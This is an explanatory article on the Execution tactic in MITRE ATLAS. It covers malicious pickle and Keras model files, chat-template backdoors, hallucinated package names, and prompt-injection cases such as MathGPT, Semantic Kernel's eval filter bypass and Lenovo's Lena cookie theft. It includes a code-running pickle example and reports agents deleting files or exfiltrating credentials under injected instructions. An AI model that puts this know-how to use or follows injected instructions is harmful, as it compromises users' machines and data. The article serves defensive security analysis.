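# The Execution tactic (AML.TA0005) in MITRE ATLAS

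## What the Execution tactic covers and how it maps to ATT&amp;CK

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Security teams use it to describe attacks in common terms and to check which attacks their defences would counter. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and the two share a layout. One heading in that layout is Execution, numbered AML.TA0005 in ATLAS, which covers the ways an adversary gets a system to run code or follow instructions that the adversary controls.

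### The parts of the catalogue

A tactic is what an adversary is trying to achieve at one stage of an attack. MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics in its July 2026 data release, from Reconnaissance, when the adversary gathers information, to Impact, when the harm occurs. Execution is the fifth, after Initial Access and AI Model Access and before Persistence, when the adversary secures a lasting foothold. Each tactic has techniques for achieving it, some of which have sub-techniques. The same technique can belong to several tactics.

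MITRE's case studies divide real incidents and researchers' exercises into steps, each labeled with one technique and one tactic. In one exercise, researchers asked ChatGPT how to upload a model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. ChatGPT recommended `huggingface-cli`, a package that did not exist in PyPI, the public store of Python packages. The researchers uploaded an empty package under that name and tracked more than 30,000 downloads. MITRE records the queries to ChatGPT as AI Model Access, the invented name as Discovery, the upload as Resource Development, the download as Initial Access, the loading of the package as Execution, and the possible harm as Impact.

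In this record, Discovery comes before Resource Development, although Discovery is tenth in the matrix and Resource Development is second, so the order of the tactics is only a rough guide to the order of an attack. The package in this case was empty, and the Execution step describes what a malicious one would have done, so a step tagged Execution does not prove that hostile code ran.

A separate field, the maturity label, which MITRE added in September 2025, shows the strength of the evidence for techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the lowest label, Feasible, as meaning that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means that it has worked in a demonstration on a realistic AI system or in a red team exercise, where testers act as attackers. Realized means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The labels show how far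 an attack has been taken, but not how common it is.

### A definition from ATT&CK, with six words added

MITRE's description of Execution in ATT&CK begins, "The adversary is trying to run malicious code." ATLAS adds "embedded in AI artifacts or software" to that sentence. An AI artifact is a file from which an AI system is built, such as a saved model or its configuration. The rest of the description is the same in both catalogues. It covers techniques that result in "adversary-controlled code running on a local or remote system" and gives the example of an adversary who runs a script in PowerShell, a command language for Windows, to look for other machines on a network.

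Read literally, this definition is too narrow for what MITRE now files under it. In one case study, an adversary's web page contained instructions in invisible, zero-size text. When a user had the page open and had let Microsoft's Bing Chat see it, the chatbot talked like a pirate and tried to coax the user into giving their name and clicking a link that would leak it. MITRE tags the step where the chatbot took up the hidden instructions as Execution, although they were only English text processed by a language model and no script ran on the user's computer.

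The choice is defensible because text that steers a model does for the adversary what a script does elsewhere. But the definition should then cover such text, and MITRE has not edited the definition since April 2025. For now, the list of techniques is a better guide to the tactic's scope than the definition.

### The techniques

Execution has six techniques and seven sub-techniques. The table lists all of them except two techniques, AI Agent Clickbait and Deploy AI Agent, which are covered after it. An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. A tool is any function the model can call, such as web search, email or a command line.

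| Entry | What gets run | Entry created | Maturity | ATT&CK reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User Execution** (AML.T0011) | An unsafe file, package, tool or link that a person opens or uses | May 2021 | Realized | None |
| Unsafe AI Artifacts (.000) | Code or behaviour-shaping text inside a model file or the parts that come with it | May 2021 | Realized | None |
| Malicious Package (.001) | Code in a software package that a user imports | March 2025 | Realized | None |
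| Poisoned AI Agent Tool (.002) | Code or instructions in a tool that the user's agent calls | January 2026 | Realized | None |
| Malicious Link (.003) | Code that starts after a user clicks a link | January 2026 | Demonstrated | T1204 |
| **Command and Scripting Interpreter** (AML.T0050) | Commands or scripts, in a shell, Python, JavaScript and the like | February 2023 | Demonstrated | T1059 |
| **LLM Prompt Injection** (AML.T0051) | An adversary's instructions, which a language model follows | October 2023 | Realized | None |
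| Direct (.000) | Instructions that the adversary enters as a user | October 2023 | Realized | None |
| Indirect (.001) | Instructions in a web page, document or other data that the model reads | October 2023 | Demonstrated | None |
| Triggered (.002) | Instructions that take effect on a user's action or an event in the system | November 2025 | Demonstrated | None |
| **AI Agent Tool Invocation** (AML.T0053) | The agent's own tools, on the adversary's behalf | October 2023 | Demonstrated | None |

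AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100) covers web content designed to lure an agent into taking an action. In its case study, a researcher's page displayed the text "Are you a computer?", and an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, which was operating a computer for its user, clicked where the page directed it. Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103) covers an adversary launching an agent on the victim's machine. In its case study, someone who had obtained an access token with excessive permissions inserted code into the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and the code was released in version 1.84.0. It launched an Amazon Q agent with all tools trusted and user interaction turned off, and instructed the agent to delete files and cloud resources.

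That case has three Execution steps: users run the tampered extension (Malicious Package), the extension starts the agent (Deploy AI Agent), and the agent receives the prompt (Direct). MITRE files the agent's use of its tools under Impact because the purpose was destruction. AI Agent Tool Invocation doesn't appear in the record, and its label is still Demonstrated. The label depends partly on which tactic the person writing up a case assigns to each step, so it doesn't mean that no real attacker has yet tried to operate an agent's tools.

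ATLAS lists Command and Scripting Interpreter as only Demonstrated, which looks even stranger because attackers have used shells and scripts for decades. This is presumably because MITRE's definition of Realized requires an incident directed at an AI-enabled system.

User Execution, at the top of the table, can cover actions that don't involve AI. One of its cases is a phishing email from APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The Execution step is opening the attachment, which was named "Appendix.pdf.zip" and contained a Windows program. The malware then sent requests to a language model hosted on Hugging Face, which returned commands for collecting the victim's data. MITRE files the generation of those commands under another tactic, AI Attack Staging.

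### The links to ATT&CK

When an ATLAS entry has a counterpart in ATT&CK, MITRE can record the counterpart's number in a reference field. Fourteen of the 16 tactics have such a reference; the exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which have no equivalent in ordinary intrusions. The reference for Execution is ATT&CK's TA0002, while AML.TA0002 is Reconnaissance in ATLAS. Dropping the "AML." prefix from AML.TA0005 gives the number of a different ATT&CK tactic, the one ATLAS references for Defense Evasion.

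At the technique level, the table has only two references. Command and Scripting Interpreter points to T1059, the ATT&CK technique of the same name, and the two descriptions open with the same sentences. The ATT&CK entry also has 13 sub-techniques for particular interpreters, including PowerShell, the Unix shell, Python, JavaScript and the command lines of network devices. ATLAS has none of these, so an analyst recording an attack on a chatbot that ended in a Unix shell has to take the Unix shell sub-technique from ATT&CK.

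The second reference links Malicious Link to T1204, ATT&CK's User Execution. Oddly, ATLAS's own User Execution technique, the parent of Malicious Link, has no reference. The missing reference can hardly mean that ATT&CK lacks a counterpart, because T1204 has the same name. Software that relied on this field to translate ATLAS records into ATT&CK would return T1204 for a victim who clicked a link but nothing for a victim who opened APT28's attachment.

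The ATT&CK reference field for LLM Prompt Injection was blank for a better reason, since the ATLAS data dates from July 2026, before ATT&CK added an entry for prompt injection. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, added "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques to the part that covers company networks. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a free study aid, counts nine additions, including AI prompt injection.

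Few of ATT&CK's Execution techniques appear in ATLAS's version of the tactic. ATT&CK includes scheduled tasks, commands to containers (isolated packages in which programs run on a server), exploitation of flaws in client software, and Poisoned Pipeline Execution, in which an adversary plants code in the automated process that builds a program. All of these could be used in an attack on a company's AI systems, but none is among ATLAS's six Execution techniques. ATLAS's entry for Malicious Link mentions Exploitation for Client Execution by name, but readers have to look that technique up in ATT&CK. ATLAS's version of the tactic supplements ATT&CK's, so an incident team will usually need both.

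### From model files to agents

The oldest entries in the table predate the tactic itself because ATLAS originally used ATT&CK's Execution tactic. When the ATLAS website launched in June 2021, MITRE (2021) counted 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, and MITRE (2021) gave the same figure in October. On 24 January 2022, MITRE created separate ATLAS entries for ten tactics, including Execution, with definitions that refer to AI.

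Of Execution's current entries, only User Execution and Unsafe AI Artifacts existed on that day. The typical danger was a person loading a bad file, and some model files run code as they load. Command and Scripting Interpreter followed in February 2023.

In October 2023, MITRE added LLM Prompt Injection, with its Direct and Indirect forms, and LLM Plugin Compromise. Plugins were add-ons that connected chatbots of that period to other services. In the September 2025 release, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. The new name fits better because "compromise" suggests a broken or infected plugin, whereas the technique covers an adversary who makes an agent use tools that work as intended.

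MITRE developed that release's agent techniques with Zenity, a security company. The release lists 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, and only one, Triggered prompt injection, went under Execution. The data file dates that entry to 4 November, some weeks after the release. The others concern what surrounds execution, such as poisoning an agent's memory, finding out which tools it has, or sending data out through them. AI Agent Clickbait and Deploy AI Agent are not on the list, and their numbers are higher than those of the techniques on it, so both must have come later.

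MITRE added Poisoned AI Agent Tool and Malicious Link on 30 January 2026. On 31 July, it revised User Execution, Unsafe AI Artifacts, Poisoned AI Agent Tool and AI Agent Tool Invocation. User Execution can now result in either code running on the host computer or "malicious AI behavior". Including the second result is the closest MITRE comes in the catalogue to acknowledging that its definition of Execution is out of date.

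### Where the border runs

For prompt injection, MITRE separates initial access from execution fairly clearly. In an exercise against Jira Service Management, a system for handling support requests, researchers submitted a ticket containing a malicious prompt through a company's public portal. MITRE classifies submitting the ticket as Initial Access. Execution begins when a support engineer asks Claude to help with the ticket and the model processes the prompt.

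The model's next action is harder to classify. AI Agent Tool Invocation belongs to three tactics: Execution, because a tool can run commands; Privilege Escalation (gaining higher permissions), because an agent often has permissions that the adversary lacks; and Lateral Movement (spreading to other systems), because the agent's tools may reach mail, files and other connected services. Each step in a case study can have only one tactic, and writers don't always choose the same one.

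Two exercises show that MITRE can tag similar steps with different tactics. In the first, researchers hid a prompt in a PDF, and Claude, using a feature that lets it operate a computer, called its shell tool to run a command that deleted the victim's file system. In the second, the prompt was in the title of a web page, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, used its terminal tool to send files with login credentials to the researchers' server. Cursor asked the user for approval before running the command, which might have stopped the attack. Both agents ran a shell command because of injected text, but MITRE tags the first call as Execution and the second as Privilege Escalation. The difference is hard to explain, because Claude's shell gave the adversary new powers just as Cursor's terminal did. Searching the catalogue by the technique number, AML.T0053, is therefore safer than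 searching by tactic.

ShadowRay (AML.CS0023) falls entirely outside the tactic. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI workloads over a cluster of computers. By default, its control panel listens on all of the machine's network connections, which can expose it to the internet, and its job submission interface did not verify users' identities. Anyone who could reach a cluster over the network could therefore run any code on it. On exposed clusters, researchers found cryptocurrency miners and reverse shells, which let an intruder keep sending commands to a machine. They also saw the live workloads of several organisations, and passwords and access keys for cloud accounts, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe.

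The attack on the Ray clusters clearly fits the definition of Execution, since adversary-controlled code ran on a remote system, but none of the seven steps in MITRE's record is tagged with that tactic. MITRE files the abuse of the job interface under Exploit Public-Facing Application, a technique that belongs only to Initial Access. It files the reverse shells under Exfiltration and the miners under Impact. As a result, a search for AML.TA0005 will return the case in which Bing Chat talked like a pirate but miss the miners on the Ray clusters.

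## Malicious models on Hugging Face: code that runs when a file is loaded

People who work with AI mostly download models, usually from Hugging Face, instead of training them from scratch. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of differences between programs that read pickle files, reports that Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026. Pickle is Python's format for saving objects, and loading a pickle file can run whatever code its maker put there. A malicious pickle is the typical case of Unsafe AI Artifacts.

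### How a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out one at a time. Most of the instructions are simple, such as putting a number on a stack or collecting items into a list. But some objects can't be rebuilt from numbers and text alone. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are in a separate file, so pickle has to call a function that reads them. The format therefore has an instruction that imports a function by name and another that calls it.

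This is a complete pickle file that prints a word when Python loads it:

```
cbuiltins
print
(S'hello'
tR.
```

The letter `c` imports a function, and the text after it gives the function's module, `builtins`, and its name, `print`. The bracket marks where the arguments begin on the stack, and `S'hello'` adds the word "hello". Then `t` groups everything after the mark as the arguments, `R` calls the function with them, and the full stop ends the program. The call is part of loading the file, so Python prints "hello" before the user has run a model.

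An attacker only has to name a different function, such as `os.system`, which passes a command to the operating system. The rest of the file can hold a model that works as expected. Pickle is working as its designers intended, so there is no bug to fix. Kellas and colleagues note that people have publicised the danger since 2011. The format spread anyway because it can save almost any Python object and because PyTorch, the main library for building models, uses it.

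### The two models that ReversingLabs found

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models to Hugging Face (AML.CS0031). Both were PyTorch files, which are essentially compressed pickles. Each pickle began with Python code that opened a reverse shell, like those on the Ray clusters, to a fixed internet address.

Hugging Face scans uploads with Picklescan, a program that checks pickle files against a list of dangerous functions. Picklescan did not mark either model as unsafe, and ReversingLabs offers two explanations. The files used an unusual kind of compression, which probably kept the scanner from reading them. They were also damaged shortly after the malicious instructions. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so a damaged file produced an error and no warning. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so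 the malicious code ran before Python reached the damage.

ReversingLabs confirmed the second explanation with two harmless files that wrote text to disk. Picklescan flagged the intact file but found no dangerous function in the damaged copy. The damaged copy still wrote the text before loading failed.

MITRE mentions only the damage to the files in its summary of the case, but the compression matters too because it also stopped PyTorch's normal loading function from opening them. A victim would have had to unpack them some other way. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the method than a finished attack, and it reported no victims. Still, the malware worked, and the site's scanner had passed it. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to catch threats in damaged files.

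### A fake organisation and a Lambda layer

A malicious file does nothing until someone loads it, and people have little reason to load a model from an unknown account. In 2023 a security researcher who goes by threlfall_hax got around this by creating Hugging Face accounts in the names of real organisations (AML.CS0027). Employees mistook the accounts for official ones and asked to join. The researcher then had full access to any models the employees uploaded and could replace them with malicious versions.

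To show what a replacement could do, the researcher put code in a model's Lambda layer, and the code gave access to the victim organisation's environment. Lambda layers are a feature of Keras, another library for building neural networks. A Lambda layer runs a Python function written by the model's author, whereas an ordinary layer does a fixed kind of arithmetic with learned numbers. Keras can save the function with the model.

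Avoiding pickle is not enough. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites CVE-2024-3660, a security advisory on Lambda layers, as evidence that the problem affects any format that mixes data with executable logic. But according to Kellas and colleagues, almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle.

### Packages that nobody meant to install

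An attacker can tamper with the software a model needs rather than with the model itself. ATLAS calls this technique Malicious Package. Switching to a safer model file format doesn't prevent it, because packages are meant to run code.

One case is `huggingface-cli`, the package name that ChatGPT invented (AML.CS0022). The attack works because a language model can give many people the same invented name, which an attacker can then register. The 30,000 downloads show how far one such name can spread, but not how many of the people who downloaded the package would have run it.

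In December 2022, someone compromised PyTorch-nightly, the pre-release version of PyTorch, through a package it depended on called `torchtriton` (AML.CS0015). They uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip, Python's package installer, fetched it instead of the real one. Anyone who used pip to install PyTorch-nightly on Linux from 25 to 30 December got the malicious package, which exposed sensitive information from their machines. PyTorch announced the compromise on 30 December and removed and renamed the dependency.

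The malicious code must have run to expose anything, but MITRE's record of the case has no Execution step, most likely because the record predates Malicious Package, which MITRE created in March 2025. As with ShadowRay, a search for the tactic will miss the case.

### The new wording of Unsafe AI Artifacts

*Unsafe AI Artifacts*, a page in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences, contains an older version of the ATLAS entry of the same name. The older version is mainly about serialization (saving a model to a file), which it describes as an opportunity for code execution. That description fits the pickle files on Hugging Face very well.

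On 31 July 2026 MITRE broadened the entry to also cover the parts bundled with a model, such as chat templates, configuration and the logic that processes inputs and outputs. Execution can occur when the user sends the model a request, which may be long after the file was loaded. An attacker doesn't have to exploit a software vulnerability, because the artifact can change the model's answers or an agent's actions through features that the software intentionally supports.

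The clause about vulnerabilities is a smaller change than it seems, since the `print` example doesn't exploit a bug either. The bigger change is that a file can now count as unsafe even if it only changes what the model does and never runs a command on the user's computer.

Chat templates show why MITRE wanted this. A language model receives one piece of text, but a conversation has separate messages from the user, the model and the operator, whose standing instructions are called a system prompt. The chat template is a short program that joins these messages into the form the model was trained on, and it runs at every request. GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

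Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, turned the template into a backdoor by adding fewer than ten lines to it, without changing the model's weights. The new lines search the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, the template inserts a hidden instruction at the top of the prompt, ahead of the operator's own. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same text as the original template.

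In one experiment, the trigger was the phrase "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. The researchers tested 18 models from seven families on 500 questions each, with the altered template, the trigger phrase, both or neither. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when both were present, but changed by less than two percentage points on average with only one. For example, one model had correctly answered that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a priest, but it changed the answer to a doctor when both were present.

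The same method worked on agents. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a template that reacted to the words on a checkout form. In all four trials, the agent sent the user's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. On a larger set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B but only 19% with Qwen3-8B, which often ran out of room for its reasoning or concentrated on the user's task.

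These were all researchers' exercises. On the day it broadened Unsafe AI Artifacts, MITRE also added a technique for tampering with templates, Modify Prompt Construction Logic, and labelled it Demonstrated. Unsafe AI Artifacts itself is labelled Realized, presumably because of malware like the pickles that ReversingLabs found, so that label isn't evidence that attackers are using templates.

### Safer formats, and how many models still use pickle

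Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022. A safetensors file holds a header and the model's weights, and it has no instruction for calling a function, so loading it can't run code the way loading a pickle can. The format is the best defence available for weights, but it doesn't cover other files that come with them, such as chat templates or the custom Python code some models need. Hugging Face's Transformers library will run that code if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option.

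Many models are still distributed as pickle files. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. At the last point, in March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 such repositories contained a pickle model. Repositories with pickle models had 2.1 billion downloads a month, but most of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so the figure doesn't show how often people loaded the pickle.

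A newer study, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), found pickle in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories. It included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas the earlier study included popular repositories of any age. The figures therefore suggest that new models use pickle far less than older models that people still download, not that pickle's share fell from 45% to 9% in a year. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had published pickle files even among the new repositories.

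### Restricted loading and scanners

PyTorch has a loader that allows a pickle to call only functions on a short approved list. It would reject the `print` example. The loader has been available since late 2022 and became the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025.

Legitimate models sometimes need functions that aren't on the list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files and found that 15.4% had at least one model that the restricted loader couldn't open. Some libraries get around this by turning the restriction off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this in its loading function. Someone with an up-to-date copy of PyTorch can therefore lose the protection without choosing to.

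The researchers built PickleBall to produce a better list of allowed functions. It analyses a library's source code to work out which functions that library's models need, then blocks the rest. They compared it with PyTorch's loader and two scanners on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
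| ModelScan | Searches the file for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches for suspicious system calls | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allows one fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allows a separate list for each library | 0 | 51 |

Both restricted loaders stopped every attack, and both scanners missed some. I'd be cautious about the exact rates.

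The harmless models were spread unevenly across libraries. A single image-recognition library, YOLOv11, supplied 51 of them and accounted for 36 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Of the 84 malicious files, 82 came from collections that earlier scanners had helped to find, so the test can't measure how many malicious models have escaped every scanner. Even with a restricted loader, an attacker might do harm by combining permitted functions, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

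Scanners also raise false alarms. When Qin and colleagues ran Picklescan on 697 harmless models, it flagged 177 (25.4%). They also surveyed new repositories, where Hugging Face had marked 21 files as "unsafe", and found nothing malicious when they inspected all 21 by hand. Most were image-recognition models that used a legitimate function that attackers also use. Users who see enough of these false warnings will probably start to ignore them.

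Their own scanner, DITTO, checks both the name of a suspicious function and how the file uses it. It follows the pickle's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to classify whether the relevant steps look like an attack. On a benchmark of 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, it missed no attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless models. That is a large improvement, but the researchers built the benchmark themselves and included attacks they had discovered while studying other scanners' weaknesses. The language model's input also includes text written by the attacker, so prompt injection is an obvious attack to try.

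None of this helps much with chat templates. Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered GGUF files to Hugging Face and later removed them. Hugging Face's scans raised no warning. When the researchers published, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, an application for running models locally, had committed to a fix. Running templates in a sandbox, which restricts what they can do to the computer, doesn't solve the problem because the attack only needs the template to add text. Comparing a template with the original developer's version reveals the extra lines, but it also flags every legitimately customised template, so someone still has to read the differences.

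### Signatures and lists of components

A digital signature shows who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. If pip had required the PyTorch team's signature, it would have rejected the false `torchtriton`. Signatures would help less with GGUF files, which circulate unsigned. Volunteers make many of these files by compressing a developer's original model, which produces a new file that the developer never signed. A volunteer could sign it, but users would still have to decide whether to trust the volunteer. The employees who joined threlfall_hax's fake organisations already trusted the wrong publisher, and a valid signature from those organisations would only have reassured them.

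MITRE also recommends an AI Bill of Materials, a full list of the artifacts and resources that went into an AI system. It is mainly useful after an attack becomes known. In January 2023, a company with such a list could have quickly found the systems that had installed `torchtriton` during those five days in December, though the list wouldn't have prevented the installation. The list also needs a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, because an entry with only a model's name and version would stay the same if someone altered the chat template.

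## MathGPT, Semantic Kernel and Lenovo's chatbot: prompts that end up as running code

A poisoned chat template works because the model receives only the finished text, with nothing to show who wrote each part. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by adding text to the model's input, without touching the model's files. This is prompt injection, and on its own it only makes the model produce more text. In MathGPT, Semantic Kernel and Lenovo's chatbot Lena, other software passed the model's output to an interpreter, a program that runs text as commands, such as Python or a browser's JavaScript engine.

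### Why a model follows text that it should only read

The text a chat template assembles can also include documents the software fetches. The model reads all of it as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that nothing inside the model separates instructions from data. Developers can put markers around outside text and train models to prioritize the operator's instructions. Both make attacks harder, but the markers are only more tokens, and the training only makes some answers more likely.

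David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model may follow it.

In ATLAS's terms, the CV carries an Indirect injection, because the model gets the instructions from a document. One of MITRE's case studies describes a Triggered injection, in which instructions in the title of a calendar invitation took effect when the user of Google's Gemini assistant later replied with something like "Thanks".

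MITRE doesn't apply the Indirect and Triggered labels consistently. In the Gemini case, it uses Indirect for the moment when the assistant reads the invitation and Triggered for the "Thanks". In a case about Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant retrieves a malicious email while answering its user, and MITRE tags that retrieval as Triggered.

MathGPT, Semantic Kernel and Lena are all cases of the Direct form, so the attacker needed only the chat box.

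### MathGPT: a website that ran what GPT-3 wrote

MathGPT was a public website that answered maths questions with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 was poor at exact arithmetic but better at writing programs to do it. The site therefore had GPT-3 turn each question into Python code, ran the code, and showed the visitor the code and the answer.

Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp tested MathGPT in January 2023 (AML.CS0016). He read about known injection prompts (Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis), then tried the site (AI-Enabled Product or Service) and suspected that it ran whatever code GPT-3 wrote. To check, he told GPT-3 to drop the maths task and do something else (Direct prompt injection), and the site printed "Hello World" (Verify Attack). MITRE classifies the use of this weakness to gain access as Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, and the use of the Python interpreter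 as AI Agent Tool Invocation.

Stumpp then asked for code that would list the server's environment variables, which are settings that a running program can read. They included the site's GPT-3 key (Unsecured Credentials). MITRE says Stumpp could have used the key to exhaust the site's query budget at its owner's expense (Financial Harm). Stumpp also asked for a computation that never ends. GPT-3 wrote an infinite loop, and the site hung until its server restarted. MITRE classifies this as a denial of service under Impact.

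MathGPT's design was a bigger problem than the injection itself. The site ran code for strangers, and the only limit on what they could run in the server's Python interpreter was an instruction to stick to maths. The teams behind MathGPT and Streamlit, the platform that hosted it, responded by filtering certain prompts and replacing the key. Replacing the key was necessary, but a filter catches only the wordings that someone has thought of, and MITRE mentions no change to how the site ran code.

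Other products have used the same design. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for companies and public authorities, describes a similar maths site and warns that an attacker could make the model write code that encrypts a connected database. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-10954* (2025) describes a real flaw in a gpt_academic plugin, which ran model-written code without a proper sandbox. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

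### Semantic Kernel: a hotel search that ran Python

Unlike MathGPT's developers, those who used Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, could run a model's output as code without knowing it. Microsoft's security researchers demonstrated this on a test agent that searched for hotels (Microsoft, 2026; AML.CS0062).

When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool and filled in one argument, the city. The tool then had to discard the hotels in other cities. To do so, it pasted the argument into a line of Python and passed the line to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. For Paris, the line was:

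```
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

This is a one-line Python function, called a lambda expression. It takes a hotel, `x`, and checks whether its city is Paris. The quotation marks mean that "Paris" is data. But the tool didn't check whether the city name itself contained a quotation mark. A quotation mark there would end the name early, and Python would treat the text after it as code.

The framework's developers had foreseen attacks on the filter and added three checks. The tool accepted only a lambda expression, rejected any line containing a name on a list of dangerous ones, and ran the line without Python's built-in functions, such as the one that opens files. The researchers' text passed all three checks. It was a valid lambda expression and used names that weren't on the list. It didn't need the built-in functions because it started from an ordinary Python object and followed the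 links between classes until it reached the part of Python that imports modules. From there it could run any command on the machine, and the researchers used it to open the Windows calculator.

MITRE tags writing the prompt as LLM Prompt Crafting and using the agent's chat window as AI-Enabled Product or Service. The prompt was formatted as a debugging message, with an instruction to pass on the malicious city value exactly as written (Direct prompt injection). The model called the search tool with that value (AI Agent Tool Invocation), and `eval` ran it (Command and Scripting Interpreter). MITRE lists the resulting control of the machine under Impact.

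MITRE tags the hotel search call as Privilege Escalation but MathGPT's tool call as Execution. MathGPT's tool was the interpreter, so calling it ran the attacker's code, whereas the hotel search ran none of that code until the `eval` step. This difference explains why the hotel search isn't tagged as Execution, but not why it is tagged as Privilege Escalation, since any user could search for hotels and the attacker gained new powers only at the next step.

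The MathGPT record also has no Command and Scripting Interpreter step, although MathGPT ran Python too. The omission is odd because MITRE created that technique on 28 February 2023, the day before the MathGPT record, and may well have had MathGPT in mind.

The flaw affected only Semantic Kernel agents that used a version of the Python package earlier than 1.39.4 and searched the framework's in-memory store with the default filter.

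### Lena: three Execution steps in one chain

In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported a flaw in Lena, Lenovo's customer support chatbot (AML.CS0060). Lena ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, according to SC Media UK. This time the code ran in a human support agent's browser.

The researchers set up a server to receive stolen data (Acquire Infrastructure) and wrote a single prompt (LLM Prompt Crafting), 400 characters long according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo's customer service AI chatbot*. They began with an ordinary question about a laptop, then told Lena to write the answer in HTML and include an image and a script that they supplied. They ended by insisting that the image was important for the customer's decision. They entered the prompt in the public chat, which MITRE tags as AI-Enabled Product or Service and Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application.

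MITRE tags the next three steps as Execution:

1. Lena follows the prompt and writes the HTML, which stays in the chat history (Direct prompt injection).
2. The researchers ask for a human, and a support agent opens the chat (User Execution).
3. The support agent's browser treats Lena's answer as part of the web page and runs the script in it (Command and Scripting Interpreter).

The script read the support agent's session cookie, the data that keeps a person logged in, and added it to the address of the image. The image didn't exist, but when the browser tried to fetch it, the browser sent the cookie to the researchers' server. MITRE files reading the cookie under Credential Access and sending it under Exfiltration. It also lists a Lateral Movement step, entering Lenovo's support platform as the employee, but says only that the researchers could have done this. Lenovo acknowledged the flaw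 and said it had taken corrective action.

The error that mattered was in the web page, which treated stored text as HTML. Web developers have known this flaw for decades as stored cross-site scripting. If the page had displayed Lena's answer as plain text, the support agent would have seen some stray code and lost nothing. The agent made no mistake, since opening the chat was part of the job. The researchers' explanation in the AI Incident Database, "People-pleasing is still the issue that haunts large language models", puts too much of the blame on the model.

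A banking chatbot had a similar flaw, but the attacker didn't have to use the chat. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* describes a PDF with HTML hidden in a payment recipient's name. When the victim uploaded the PDF and asked the chatbot to add the recipient, the chatbot repeated the name, the script ran, and the attacker could take over the victim's session. The PDF also included a mild request to show the full name, giving its strangeness as the reason. Blunter instructions were more likely to trigger the chatbot's apparent safeguards against prompt injection. A filter that looks for commands to the model is a poor defence here, because the model only has to copy a name.

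### The first systematic study

Three cases are too few to show whether these flaws extend beyond a few carelessly built products. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, by researchers at two Chinese universities and one Australian university, was the first systematic search for such flaws. RCE, or remote code execution, means running one's own code on somebody else's machine. MITRE also has a record of the study (AML.CS0052).

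The researchers analysed the source code of frameworks for building LLM applications, without running it, to find functions that execute a user's input or a model's response. They then searched public code repositories for the addresses of live applications that probably used those functions, and wrote prompts to reach the functions. When a model refused, they added simple jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. When the code ran in a sandbox, they tried to break out of it.

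*A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports an early count of 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks. Twelve allowed remote code execution, and one let attackers read or write files. Of 51 applications tested, 17 were vulnerable, 16 of them to remote code execution. MITRE gives a later count of 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, two of the best known.

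These figures are now dated, and the share of vulnerable applications does not estimate the rate among LLM applications in general, because the researchers looked for ones that were likely to be vulnerable. The finding about frameworks has held up better. A flaw in a framework affects every product that uses the flawed function, and Semantic Kernel had such a flaw in 2026. Later studies also report a wider range of outcomes. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) cites work in which attacks on agents led to database commands, shell commands and access to files outside the permitted folders.

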